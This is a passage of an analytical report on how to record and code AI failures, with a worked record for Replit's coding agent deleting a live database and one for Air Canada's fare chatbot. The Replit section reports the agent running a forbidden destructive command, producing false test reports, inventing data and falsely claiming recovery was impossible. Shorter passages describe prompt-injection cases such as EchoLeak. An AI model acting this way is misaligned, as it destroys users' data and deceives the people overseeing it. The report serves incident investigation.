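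| Medical-device codes | Investigation: log review, information from staff. Finding: old page returned. Conclusion: cause traced to maintenance | Through the type of investigation, and codes for "not yet known" and "not established" |

Only the medical-device codes come close to recording that nobody was responsible for removing old pages. MIT's values would be the same for almost any wrong answer from a chatbot.

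### Known and potential causes

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor designed GMF for news reports, which seldom contain technical details. An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which the report usually makes clear. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, together with technical knowledge, to judge which technology the system used and what went wrong with it. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, annotators mark a label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. They can also attach the passages that support a label and their reasons for choosing it.

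In the first 41 incidents, the annotators found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, which is a reason to give a record more than one box for causes. They marked about 49% of their labels as known. That figure overstates how well the causes are known, because it includes the goals, which are nearly always known. The averages in the paper imply 304 labels, of which 148 were known and 49 described goals. If all the goals were known, about 39% of the labels for technologies and causes were known.

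Using earlier incidents to label causes is a weak point. In one example, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The labelled causes include limited training data and distributional bias, meaning that the model learned a skewed pattern from its data. These labels are based on general expertise, similar incidents at other companies, and press reports, including a passage on the difficulty of Arabic dialects. None of this shows what Facebook's training data contained. If the first few such labels are guesses, annotators who look them up will tend to repeat them, and the repetition may then look like evidence.

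Some causes are also easier to mark as known than others. On the database's website, the most common known cause is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, and the most common potential cause is "limited dataset", with 26. A generalization failure means little more than that the system did badly on inputs unlike its training data. It is easy to be sure of because it nearly restates the failure. A limited dataset would explain more, but outsiders can rarely see the dataset. An analyst who kept only the known causes would probably have more reliable labels, but those labels would explain less about why the systems failed.

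In a similar example from Ezell and colleagues, annotators attributed offensive remarks by Luda, a Korean chatbot, to distributional bias. With internal records, an investigator could have examined whether the developer's instructions to human raters had biased the feedback used in training, which a developer can correct. Another problem for GMF is that the database's taxonomy fields are optional, and most entries contain only basic details such as the title, date and deployer, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

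Even so, a confidence mark for each cause is worth copying, along with the supporting passages, because the mark alone shows how sure the annotator felt but not why. For example, one annotator may enter "known" after reading a company's own investigation, and another after reading about a similar case.

### Entity, intent and timing

MIT's taxonomy, set out in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, is much quicker to apply because it has only three fields with three values each. The entity field is an AI system, a human or "other". The intent field is "intentional" if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, "unintentional" if it was unexpected, and otherwise "other". The timing field is before deployment, after deployment or "other".

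*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) uses the taxonomy to organise 1,725 risks, or things that might go wrong, from 74 existing frameworks. Sidhu and colleagues point out that MIT's incident tracker now applies the same fields to events that have happened, and ask how far categories made for risks can be adapted to incidents.

The timing and entity fields fit failure records poorly. Operators record failures of systems in use, so nearly every record would have the timing "post-deployment". The timing field would be more useful if it described when the cause arose, because the developer normally has to correct a fault from before deployment. The entity is ambiguous whenever a system does something wrong that a person made possible. For example, the shop's chatbot stated the false rule, but people had left the old page in place.

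The entity field also has no separate "unknown" value, so a flood that destroys a server and a case that nobody could decide would both be coded "other". According to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, 20% of the repository's risks are coded "other" for entity and 31% for intent.

The intent field is the most useful of the three for a failure database because it separates attacks from accidents. It is safer, though, to record only people's intent. Coders can often find out whether a person planted a malicious instruction, but they cannot tell from a log whether an agent that copied a hidden answer "intended" to do so.

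### Factors and the logs behind them

Ezell and colleagues borrow from the study of human error in aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. *System factors* are problems in development, or in parts that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and *scaffolding*, the software that passes text between the user, the model and its tools. For example, in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its standing instructions. *Contextual factors* are specific to one use, such as an unclear task, an unavailable tool or an outdated page.

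*Cognitive errors* are flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term only for observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think like humans. These errors arise from the other factors and are the closest to the event, so they are usually more like a failure mechanism than a failure cause.

The three groups are useful partly because they point to repairs by different people. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent send a user's data to a stranger, the developer can improve the filtering of inputs, and the operator can block websites known to contain such text. The groups work less well for counting factors, because some factors fit more than one group. A badly chosen training reward, for example, is part of the system but also encodes the task. Ezell and colleagues would let the analyst choose whichever group best suggests a repair.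 That is sensible in a single investigation, but two coders can then file the same factor under different headings.

A more serious gap is that the framework from Ezell and colleagues has no group for organisational influences or unsafe supervision. These are the upper two of the four levels of causes in HFACS, the aviation taxonomy they cite as an example. The lower two are preconditions for unsafe acts and the unsafe acts themselves. The framework therefore has no obvious place to record that nobody at the shop had the job.

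Its list of evidence is probably its most useful part in practice. The table condenses the list and shows which kind of factor each item can help identify.

| Evidence to keep | System | Contextual | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs | Yes | | |
| User's question, retrieved pages and other outside information | | Yes | |
| Tool versions, permissions, contents and errors | | Yes | |
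| Model's written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers, actions, times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version, settings and access to the system, mainly for repeating the event | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Claims about cognitive errors have the narrowest support. They depend on the model's outputs, attempts to repeat the event, and written reasoning that may not match how the model reached its answer. In EchoLeak, an email attack on Copilot, public information was enough to identify a malicious message and software that failed to filter it, but not to show whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands as untrusted or had recognised them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues rightly record both possibilities rather than guessing.

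Not all of this evidence belongs in the first report, partly because logs contain personal data. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the report give the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and redacted logs. Developers and operators should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component for investigators who ask. But in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements that the companies would store nothing. An investigation that begins in the sixth week after a failure may therefore have no logs. An operator should copy the relevant logs into the failure record on the day of the complaint.

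### What the investigator did, found and concluded

The most developed model for recording an investigation comes from medicine. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) explains how to code reports about devices that have failed or harmed somebody. A codes describe the problem with the device, and IMDRF (2020) limits them to observations, not possible reasons or causes. B codes give the type of investigation, C codes the findings and D codes the conclusion about the root cause.

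In one of the guide's examples, doctors remove an implanted device because its battery has run down too early. The manufacturer finds that a faulty capacitor was drawing too much current. The findings and conclusion now point to the capacitor, but the problem code remains the early loss of charge, because problem codes should always reflect what people observed at the time. An AI record needs the same rule, so "false statement" should stay in place after the investigator has found the old page.

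The codes also distinguish between reasons a cause is unknown. While an investigation is open, the manufacturer can enter that the method is undecided, the results are pending or the conclusion is not yet available. None of these entries may appear in the final report. If the investigation ends without an answer, the manufacturer can code "cause not established", or use a narrower code for an unidentified cause within the device. In one case, a dialysis machine's alarm failed to sound, and the manufacturer received neither the device nor its logs. The code "device not returned" records why the cause is unknown.

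Knowing what an investigator has ruled out is just as useful. IMDRF (2026) lists "device problem excluded" among that year's new codes in its release notes. Without such a value in a failure record, a reader can't tell whether somebody checked the prompt and ruled it out as a cause or nobody read it.

In one of the guide's examples, AI software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays missed a case in a 73-year-old patient with COPD, a chronic lung disease, and the patient needed intensive care. The finding is a problem with AI training or validation, and the conclusion is that the training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The only types of investigation listed are a review of the event log and an analysis of information from the hospital.

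Neither method would normally reveal what was in the training data. A log can show that the software treated the patient's lung as normal, and the hospital can confirm that the patient had pneumonia, but somebody has to look at the data to count the elderly patients in it. The example also mentions that the problem came to light only with version 2.3, after an update to improve the detection of other conditions. If earlier versions had learned from the same unbalanced data and flagged such patients correctly, the update would be at least as plausible a cause. The case is an illustration, and real investigators might have done more, but the separate fields make the gap in the evidence easy to find, whereas a single box containing "biased training data" would have hidden it.

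The guide's own examples sometimes mix findings with conclusions. In an example about a wheelchair that moved by itself, the conclusion code "cause not established" is listed as a finding. In another, about an implanted defibrillator, the finding "device problem excluded" is listed as a conclusion. The codes alone also do not show which method supports which cause when a report has several of each, so an AI schema should link each cause to its evidence.

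It should also avoid using the word "training" on its own. Find-A-Code's *Investigation conclusion of events related to devices* reproduces a related list from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which includes the entry "cause traced to training". This presumably refers to training people, but someone coding AI failures could easily read it as training a model.

### Causes inside the model

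The investigator can establish much of the cause from the shop's log because it contains the old page. If the search had returned the current page and the chatbot had still said sixty days, the investigator would have had to experiment on the system. The chatbot's own explanation would have helped little, since models' accounts of themselves are unreliable.

The simplest experiment is to ask the same question many times with the same model version, prompt and documents. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much, and a number called the seed can fix the random choices, so Ezell and colleagues suggest including both in reports. If the chatbot says sixty days in 30 of 100 runs, the investigator knows that the failure is repeatable and can compare its rate with the rate in later experiments, but still doesn't know the cause.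 Even 100 runs without a failure don't show that the system is free of the problem, because a chatbot that fails 2% of the time has about a 13% chance of producing that result.

The next step is to change one component and repeat the runs. Suppose the engineer deletes a line about Christmas returns from the prompt, and failures drop from 30 in 100 runs to 1 in 100. That line contributed to the failures, at least in this configuration. It may not be the only cause, since another model might have handled the same line correctly.

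Changing one component at a time can also miss a cause. For example, the prompt and a stored example answer might both mention sixty days, with either enough to mislead the model. Deleting only one changes nothing, so the investigator may wrongly rule out both. Some changes do harm only in combination, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-4o, and adding them to the old version one by one won't reveal the harm. Testing every combination would solve this, but ten components with two settings each already give 1,024 combinations.

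Comparing versions is often quicker. The makers of the X-ray software could run the missed scan, and others like it, through the version before 2.3. If the old version flags them and the new one does not, something in the update contributed to the misses. The change log lists what changed, but an update usually contains many changes, and the comparison does not show which were responsible. The comparison is also impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old version, as may happen to a shop that rents its model.

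Inspecting the training data can show that examples of a certain kind are missing, rare or wrong. For the X-ray software, this would mean counting the scans of elderly patients with COPD. A low count makes the explanation plausible, but the software might have missed the case even with balanced data. To find out, the developer would have to add such scans, retrain the model and test it on patients who were not in the training data. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so one retrained model is weak evidence. Retraining a large language model is seldom practical, and most operators cannot see the training data. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to document training data and methods and share the documents with investigators on request.

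### The case against root causes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that searching for a root cause is a mistake. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a problem of control. People, organisations and machines each control some process, and an accident happens when they fail to enforce a constraint that would have prevented it. Investigators who use her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), examine that whole control structure instead of looking for the part that broke.

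For the shop, the constraint is that the chatbot states only the current policy. An analyst would list the people who could have enforced it, including the manager who sets the policy, the editor of the website, the engineer who maintains the chatbot and the staff who receive complaints. For each, the analyst would ask what they were responsible for, what they knew, and why their actions made sense to them. The analyst might find that the manager told the editor about the new policy but had no reason to tell the engineer, and that complaints about refunds never reached the engineer either. Deleting the old page would leave both problems in place, so the next policy change would cause the same failure.

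This approach works well when every component does what its specification requires, as when the search software returned the closest match and the model repeated it accurately. The approach also guards against dropping a fact because it does not fit the chosen cause. In IMDRF's wheelchair example, the user reported that the chair had rolled into a busy junction unprompted. The technician found no defect that could explain the movement, but found that the brakes had missed their maintenance. The guide leaves the brakes uncoded as an independent finding, not directly related to the root cause. Leveson would probably object, because working brakes might have limited the movement whatever started it.

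CAST produces a long explanation that can't be tallied with two hundred others. It also takes more time and interviews than a shop will give to every wrong answer. A supplier that wants to know whether its last update caused failures at many shops needs the same field, filled in the same way, in every record. HFACS codes can be counted and can cover supervision and organisation as well as the last error, but they don't record how one level affected another.

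Leveson's objection is convincing against recording a single root cause, but much less convincing against using fields to record causes. A database can list as many contributing factors per failure as the evidence supports, and attach a full systems analysis to the few failures that justify one. Analysts then need to know which factors investigators checked, because unexamined factors distort a count just as unknown harm does. If investigators listed the prompt as a factor in 20 of 100 failures but checked it in only 40, the true share could be from 20% to 80%. They probably checked the prompt mostly where they already suspected it.

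### Recommended cause fields

Each cause entry should include a grade for the kind of evidence behind it, because two coders can check the kind of evidence more easily than a feeling of confidence.

| Grade | Use it when |
|---|---|
| Tested | Changing the factor, and nothing else, changed how often the failure occurred |
| Traced | A log, document or settings file shows that the factor was present or absent in this failure |
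| Inferred | The factor fits the evidence, but so does at least one other explanation |
| Reported | Somebody has stated it, and the coder has not checked |

The fields below combine the useful parts of the four schemas. Every field can hold several entries, and each entry has a status: contributed, excluded, not examined, not yet known or could not be established. The last column gives grades for the shop's entries, assuming the engineer removed the old page, asked the question again many times and got the right answer.

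| Field | What it covers | Entry for the shop's chatbot | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The process that led directly to the failure mode | Search returned a replaced page; model restated it | Traced |
| Information and task | Instructions, documents and data in this particular use | Replaced page still in the collection | Tested |
| Tools and outside services | Programs and suppliers the system relied on | Order lookup excluded: the system did not call it | Traced |
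| Design and model training | Choices made before this use | Search software ignores page dates | Traced |
| Organisation and oversight | Jobs, checks and communication between people | Nobody had the job of removing old pages | Reported |
| Deliberate act | Whether a person meant to cause the failure | Excluded: no sign of one | Inferred |

"Traced" means that the evidence shows the fault was present, not that fixing it would have prevented the failure. A settings file proves that the search software ignored dates, but only an experiment can show that sorting by date would have prevented the false answer. The grade for the unassigned job can rise once someone checks the job descriptions.

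Each entry also needs the method, a link to the evidence, the date and the coder's name. The record as a whole needs a reason why the investigation stopped, such as "repair found", "logs deleted", "supplier refused access" or "not worth the cost". If a later test overturns an entry, the coder should mark it as replaced but leave it visible, so that users of older figures can see what changed. When the record closes, the coder must replace any "not yet known" with one of the other values.

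Analysts can count all the entries or only those with the two stronger grades, but the stricter count is also biased, because some causes are easier to confirm than others. A retrieval failure usually leaves the wrong page in the log, where an engineer can find it in minutes. Confirming a fault inside a model may take hundreds of runs, or access that the operator doesn't have. Leaving out the inferred causes therefore makes retrieval and tools seem to cause a larger share of failures than they do, so analysts should publish both counts.

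## Two AI failures coded field by field

Public sources can fill in most of the record for some AI failures and much less for others. In the first record below, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. In the second, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. Both records use the illustrative list of failure modes and the four evidence grades. "Unknown" marks facts that the people involved have not made public.

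### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had spent about nine days building an app with Replit's agent when the agent deleted the production database, which held live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies, and the agent then wrongly claimed that recovery was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, and it worked.

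Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post on 20 July that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", which he said should never be possible. NDTV reproduces the post. Masad also promised a post-mortem, but Replit doesn't appear to have published one, so the evidence is mostly Lemkin's posts, his screenshots of the agent's messages, and Masad's replies. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes several of the screenshots.

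Even the date of the deletion is uncertain. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* quotes a post dated 18 July in which Lemkin places the deletion at the end of "yesterday", which would be 17 July, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* gives 18 July.

| Field | Entry | Reason for a disputed value |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 or 18 July 2025 | Lemkin's post suggests the 17th, but the time zone is unclear |
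| System and version | Replit's agent, version unknown; model reported as Claude 4 Sonnet | heise online qualifies the model's name with "apparently" |
| Required function | Build the app as asked; change nothing without permission | The ban comes from Lemkin's instruction file, so it applies to his project only |
| Failure mode | Forbidden action | "Wrong action" would fit if no rule had been in force |
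| Mechanism | Agent ran a command that changed the database (reported) | The agent's own message is the only source for the command |
| Design cause | Development and live app shared one database (reported) | Lemkin states this and Masad's repair implies it, but no log or settings file is public |
| Organisational cause | Unknown | Nobody has described how Replit approved the shared database |
| Detection | User, after the agent wrote that the database appeared empty | The agent gave the first sign, but Lemkin's questions brought out the deletion |
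| Severity | Degraded or critical | Nobody counted how often the agent obeyed the ban |
| Harm | Temporary loss of data; lost working time, amount uncertain | Some summaries call the loss permanent, but Lemkin reported a successful rollback |
| Corrective action | Rollback; separate databases for development and live use | Whether every record came back is unknown |
| Main sources | SaaStr; posts by Lemkin and Masad | First-hand accounts take precedence over summaries |

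The failure mode depends on which rule the agent broke. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but he also wrote in his post that "we rewrote core pages" that day, so a second coder could reasonably doubt that the freeze still applied. The instruction file is better evidence because, according to heise online, it prohibited any change without explicit permission and required the agent to show proposed changes first. The coder should quote that rule in the record instead of relying on the freeze.

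Lemkin's eleven all-caps warnings are weaker evidence than they appear. SaaStr links them to the freeze, but in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) they seem to concern a separate problem, a set of 4,000 records about fictional people.

The mechanism is less certain than the agent's confession suggests. The agent wrote that it ran `npm run db:push` because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. Developers usually set up that command to make a database's structure match the code. If the database was already empty, something else had emptied it, perhaps an earlier command. If it only looked empty, the first fault was in the query, and the command then did the damage. The word "panicked" doesn't help decide between these explanations because it doesn't describe a checkable process.

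The agent's messages are also poor evidence because it had already produced false test reports and was wrong about the rollback. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and would have found that "it was wrong". He may have meant its claim about recovery, because Masad had confirmed the deletion. Masad's statement deserves more weight than the agent's because it was an admission by the company responsible. Both are still "reported" under the four grades, so each entry with that grade should also name the person or system that made the statement.

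Severity is disputed partly because coders can draw the system boundary in different places. A coder who treated Lemkin's app as the failed system would choose "critical", because the app had lost its data. The system in this record is Replit's agent, so the damage to the app is a consequence of the failure. Lemkin says the agent broke several freezes, including another one on 20 July, which makes "critical" plausible for its failure to obey the ban on changes. "Degraded" would be right if the agent usually obeyed the ban. The Register also reports that Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, but that rating can't replace a count of those actions.

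The harm field shows how errors can spread through summaries. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry marked as AI-generated, records "permanent data loss", although the data was recovered. It also states that the agent invented data to cover up the deletion, whereas in The Register's account the invented data came earlier and hid bugs. heise online reports that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work, but TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* gives 100 hours as the time he spent using the agent. The time he spent need not equal the work he lost, especially given the recovery.

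The app was not yet in commercial use. According to Tianzhou (2026) in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, Lemkin wrote that the outcome "might have been much worse" if the failure had happened a few weeks later. That is a good reason to investigate the failure thoroughly, but the harm field should contain only the harm that occurred.

### The false claim about recovery

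The agent's claim that nobody could restore the database needs its own linked record, as do the false test reports. Lemkin's posts contain two versions of the claim. The first is that rollbacks didn't cover databases. Replit's quick-start documentation, quoted in The Stack, contradicts this, so the mode is "false statement". The second is that the agent had destroyed every version of the database, which is a "false report of own work". Coders might choose different modes for the same message. The mode list's rule is to prefer "false report of own work" wherever the statement concerns the system's own actions, but the coder has to split the message into its two claims before applying the rule.

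According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". This could explain the false statement about what rollbacks cover, but not why the agent claimed to have destroyed versions that still existed. It also doesn't belong among the causes of the deletion, because listing it there could lead a reader to conclude that better documentation would have saved the database.

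Repairs should be linked to causes in the same way. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database and the published app connects to a separate production database. This directly addresses the shared database. But an agent that ignores a freeze can still change code without permission. After Replit announced a planned chat-only mode, SaaStr wrote that it would not truly enforce a freeze.

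### The bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel. Air Canada refused a partial refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal's decision, is the best source because it quotes the answer from Moffatt's screenshot and weighs both sides' documents.

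Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, described a chatbot in general terms as an automated system that responds to a user's input. The parties implicitly agreed only that Moffatt had not been talking to an employee. Rivers's description fits both a language model and a program that selects from answers staff wrote in advance. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes prepared answers quite plausible but doesn't prove that the chatbot used them.

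| Field | Entry | Reason for a disputed value |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 November 2022 | This is the date of the answer, not of the decision in February 2024 |
| System and version | Air Canada's website chatbot; type, supplier and version unknown | The tribunal received no information about its nature |
| Required function | Give customers accurate information about fares (inferred) | Air Canada stated no function, but the tribunal required reasonable care over accuracy |
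| Failure mode | False statement | "Unsupported statement" would fit if no source for the policy were accepted |
| Mechanism | Unknown | The answer could have been generated, retrieved or written in advance |
| Causes | Unknown | The tribunal's finding about care does not explain how the error arose |
| Detection | Customer; an employee admitted the error on 8 February 2023 | The date on which Moffatt first noticed the conflict is unknown |
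| Severity | Degraded or critical | The decision covers one answer to one person |
| Harm | Financial loss to one person: C$650.88 as awarded | The order for C$812.02 also includes interest and fees |
| Corrective action | Air Canada noted the issue for an update; outcome unknown | An intention to update is not a completed repair |
| Main source | Civil Resolution Tribunal | It had documents from both sides |

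A careful coder might leave this case out of an AI failure database. OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), also marked as AI-generated, calls the chatbot "AI-powered", and one headline listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* describes it as inventing the refund policy, but the decision supports neither description. Whether to include the case depends on the database's entry rule. If the rule accepts alleged AI involvement, the coder can include the case with "AI involvement: unknown", but if it requires confirmed involvement, the coder should leave the case out.

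"False statement" is the better mode because an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline defended the stricter policy throughout. The evidence is incomplete, however. Air Canada filed only part of what was apparently the linked page, and the decision gives no date for the screenshot. The airline also relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, without submitting the relevant part. A strict coder could therefore conclude that nobody had proved which policy applied in November 2022. A useful rule is to accept an operator's own account of its policy unless other evidence contradicts it.

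The link does not change the failure mode. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. A coder can likewise judge the answer by the words the customer received.

The causes are harder to fill in, because the tribunal's finding determines who has to pay but could be mistaken for a root cause. The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", which a coder could record as "nobody checked the answers" and grade as traced. However, the decision contains no evidence about who wrote or checked the answers, or how often. Pan and colleagues class the incident mainly as a failure at the level of technical components, which also seems premature when nobody has described the components.

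The amount of the loss needs checking too. The decision lists ticket prices of C$794.98 and C$845.38, which add up to C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36. Its figures for the outbound flight at the reduced fare (C$380 plus C$62.12 in charges and C$22.11 in tax) add up to C$464.23, but it used C$474.23. Each error reduced the award by C$10. With both errors corrected, the tribunal's method gives an overpayment of C$670.88. The record should keep C$650.88 as the amount awarded and add C$670.88 as a calculated value, with the calculation attached.

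### Existing codes for the same cases

The AI Incident Database shows machine-made labels based on MIT's taxonomy for both cases. The three causal fields are identical: the entity is AI, the intent is unintentional and the timing is post-deployment. Only the type of risk differs, with "lack of capability or robustness" for Replit and "false or misleading information" for Air Canada. The first label is debatable because the agent could evidently change the database but lacked permission to do so. The second label describes the failure well but doesn't explain why it happened.

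Coders using Pan and colleagues' levels would also disagree about the Replit failure, because running the command could count as a skipped check in the operating loop or as unauthorised conduct. If coders recorded the highest affected level, they would code it as conduct. Neither level clearly covers the shared database, which is a good reason to record it separately as a cause.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish between an agent that acts and a person who acts on its output, and that distinction fits these two failures well. Replit's agent changed the database itself, whereas the chatbot caused no loss until Moffatt relied on its answer to buy tickets. Developers can therefore look for different safeguards, such as restricting the agent's permissions and checking the chatbot's answers.

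### Finding and preventing similar failures

A reader of the Replit record can check whether an agent has access to live data, then search for similar cases. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran destructive commands during a server migration. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes another that deleted a company's reservations and customer records. If the agents had permission to run such commands, both cases would count as "wrong action" and a search for "forbidden action" alone might miss them, so it would be safer to search for deleted data under both modes.

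Both later cases also involved deleted backups, so a rollback like Lemkin's may not be available to the next user. A useful check is whether the agent can access the backups as well as the database. The most valuable item missing from the Replit record is the database's command log, which would show what emptied the database and when. It could raise the mechanism's grade from "reported" to "traced".

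The Air Canada record is useful for writing a test. An airline can ask its chatbot whether passengers may apply after travelling, then compare the answer with the page it links to. The test works for any kind of chatbot, but the case should not be cited as evidence of how often language models invent policies. The most useful missing fact is how the chatbot produced its answer. If staff wrote it in advance, other customers who asked the same question probably received the same wrong advice, and one edit could have corrected it. If a model generated it, some customers may have received the right advice, and the airline would have had to repeat the question many times to find out how often the chatbot got it wrong.

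## Checking the records and the coders

A failure database needs checks by both software and people. A simple program could have caught the addition errors in the Air Canada decision. But it would have accepted the false claim that Lemkin, the Replit user, lost his data permanently, because "permanent data loss" is a valid entry. Only someone who had read his later posts would know it was wrong. The coders' choices also need checking, since two careful people can read the same log and choose different codes.

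### ISO's criteria as checks

Selvik and Isaksen list five marks of good data from the quality clause of ISO 14224. They transfer to AI records with little change:

| ISO's criterion | Check for AI failure records | Problem it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Complete in relation to the specification | Every required field has a value, or a code that explains why it has none | No model version |
| Complies with definitions, data types and formats | Every code is on the list for its field | "Hallucinated" entered as a failure mode |
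| Accurate input, transfer, handling and storage | A second person compares a sample of entries with their sources | Sixty affected customers became six |
| Sufficient population and adequate period | Each published figure states how many systems and days of use it covers | A comparison with a prompt that ran for three days |
| Relevant to the user's need | Somebody can name a decision that each field serves | A field that nobody has used in two years |

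Software can check every record against the first two criteria, which may be why databases tend to focus on them. But completeness is the easiest criterion to meet with bad data, because people can fill in a field by guessing. Selvik and Isaksen put quality above quantity and want data collectors to understand both the equipment and the later analysis, and to have access to documents and experts. The shop's employee who takes a complaint knows nothing about prompt versions, so the form should get the version from the system and ask the employee only to describe what the customer saw.

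A form should reject impossible entries but only query improbable ones. If it rejects an unusual but true entry, the reporter will enter something false that the form accepts.

| Entry | Response |
|---|---|
| Detection date before the failure began | Reject |
| Configuration not in use on the failure date | Reject |
| "Forbidden action" without the text of the rule | Reject |
| Closed record with a cause "not yet known" | Reject |
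| "Incipient" severity, but the failure harmed somebody | Query: an incipient failure has not yet affected any function |
| Test event that harmed a customer | Query: unusual, but tests can do real damage |

Date checks work only if everyone means the same thing by each date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template asks for an end date without defining it. For the shop, the end date could be the day the engineer removed the old page or the day the last customer got his money back. Uncertain dates need an earliest and a latest value. With "17 to 18 July" in the Replit record, the software should flag an error only if no date in that range fits the record's other dates.

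Totals need checking too. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports that dropping 66 of 286 incidents left 214, but 286 minus 66 is 220. It also helps to list the records that contribute most to a total. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to count cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found 12 matching incidents for 2025 and put the number of cases between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the incidents concerned individuals, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. One or two records therefore probably supply almost the whole total, and an analyst should read those first.

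Software can confirm that every claim has a source, but not that the source supports it, so a second person should open each source for a sample of records and look for the exact value. The software should save a copy of each source, since web pages change, and it can search for duplicates with the kind of text matching that Russo and colleagues tested for linking reports to incidents.

### "Unknown", "not applicable" and "not asked"

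An empty field can mean three things. Suppose a record has a field for whether a person approved the system's action. "Unknown" means somebody looked, but the evidence didn't show whether anyone had approved it. "Not applicable" means the field doesn't fit this system, because the system only answers questions and takes no actions. "Not asked" means nobody looked, perhaps because the record is older than the field.

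The difference can change a result considerably. Imagine 200 records with these entries:

| Did a person approve the action? | Records |
|---|---|
| Yes | 50 |
| No | 30 |
| Unknown | 40 |
| Not asked | 30 |
| Not applicable | 50 |

Only 150 of the 200 records involve an action, and the share of those with approval is between 33% (50 of 150) and 80% (120 of 150). Among the 80 records with a definite answer, it is 62.5%. If the last three rows were all blank, an analyst might divide 50 by 200 and report that people had approved 25% of the actions. The codes also show how to narrow the range, since somebody can go back to the 30 records where nobody asked, but probably can't do much about the 40 where the evidence is missing.

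Automatic coding can mix up these codes without anyone noticing. In the software from Mengesha and colleagues, the language model may answer "indeterminate" and is instructed to choose it over "false" when in doubt, which is sensible because a short description often leaves out the relevant fact. But the software also enters "indeterminate" if the connection to the model fails three times, even though no model has assessed the incident. "Not asked" would be the right code for those records, and an operator could then run them again.

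"Not applicable" answers can also make coders seem more consistent than they are. *Development of the major trauma case review tool*, from a study of hospital care, counts them alongside "yes" and "no" when measuring agreement. If a question obviously doesn't apply to 60 of 100 records and two coders agree on 24 of the other 40, their agreement is 84% overall but only 60% on those 40. It seems better to publish both figures. The hospital researchers also had their data entered twice, which finds typing errors but not errors of judgement.

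### When "other" and "unknown" grow

If the share of failures coded "other" rises, systems may have begun to fail in new ways. If so, many of the descriptions that coders add will describe the same thing. If the descriptions instead match failures that already have a code, the coders need training or the definitions need revising.

The share of "other" records can also rise when nothing new has happened. Suppose 10 of 100 records are "other", and the shop then repairs a fault that had caused 50 false statements. The next period has 10 "other" records among 50, so the share has doubled while the number is unchanged, which is why analysts should look at both.

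If the share of "unknown" entries rises, the operator may be keeping logs for less time, or a supplier may have stopped reporting model versions. Recent records also contain more unknowns because investigators haven't finished with them, so a fair comparison uses records of the same age, such as each record as it stood 60 days after the failure. A sudden fall also needs checking. If the share drops from 40% to 5% in the month when a manager sets a target for complete records, coders have probably started to guess.

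### How much of the AI Incident Database has codes

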